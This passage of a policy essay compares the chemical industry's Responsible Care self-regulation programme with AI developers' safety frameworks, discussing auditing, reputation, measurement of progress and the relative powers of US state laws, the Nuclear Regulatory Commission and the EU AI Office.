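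In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King later wrote that successful programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, evaluate compliance impartially (often with outside checks), and give members a way to negotiate new rules. Responsible Care moved in this direction. The trade magazine Chemical Processing later described the programme's compliance and auditing requirements as mandatory, but this does not show that the new requirements reduced pollution.

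### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI frameworks share some of Responsible Care's main weaknesses. Most let a company set its own standard and judge whether it has met that standard. AI developers also share a reputation, as chemical companies did after Bhopal, so careful developers have a reason to want the others to behave better. But an industry can sometimes improve its image more easily than its conduct, so protecting that reputation may not reduce danger.

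The evidence on who joins applies less well to AI. Companies that polluted more were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI, whose safety frameworks score highest, were also the first to publish one. In AI, companies that join and then do less than they promised seem a bigger problem than bad performers that join to deflect criticism.

Progress is also much harder to measure in AI. King and Lenox could use ten years of public emissions data, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI developers publish no comparable figures, and catastrophes are so rare that several years without one would be little evidence that safeguards are adequate.

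Several AI frameworks let a company weaken its safeguards in response to what a rival does, so it can do this without breaking its promise. Responsible Care's codes, by contrast, did not let a chemical company pollute more because a rival did.

Only a few companies develop the most capable AI models, so inspecting them all is practical, as it was in the nuclear industry. But those companies compete much harder than nuclear operators did, and their regulators are newer and mostly weaker. American state laws mainly punish a developer for breaking its own framework, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant it considered unsafe. The EU's AI Office has powers closer to the commission's, because it can reject a company's judgment of what risk is acceptable.
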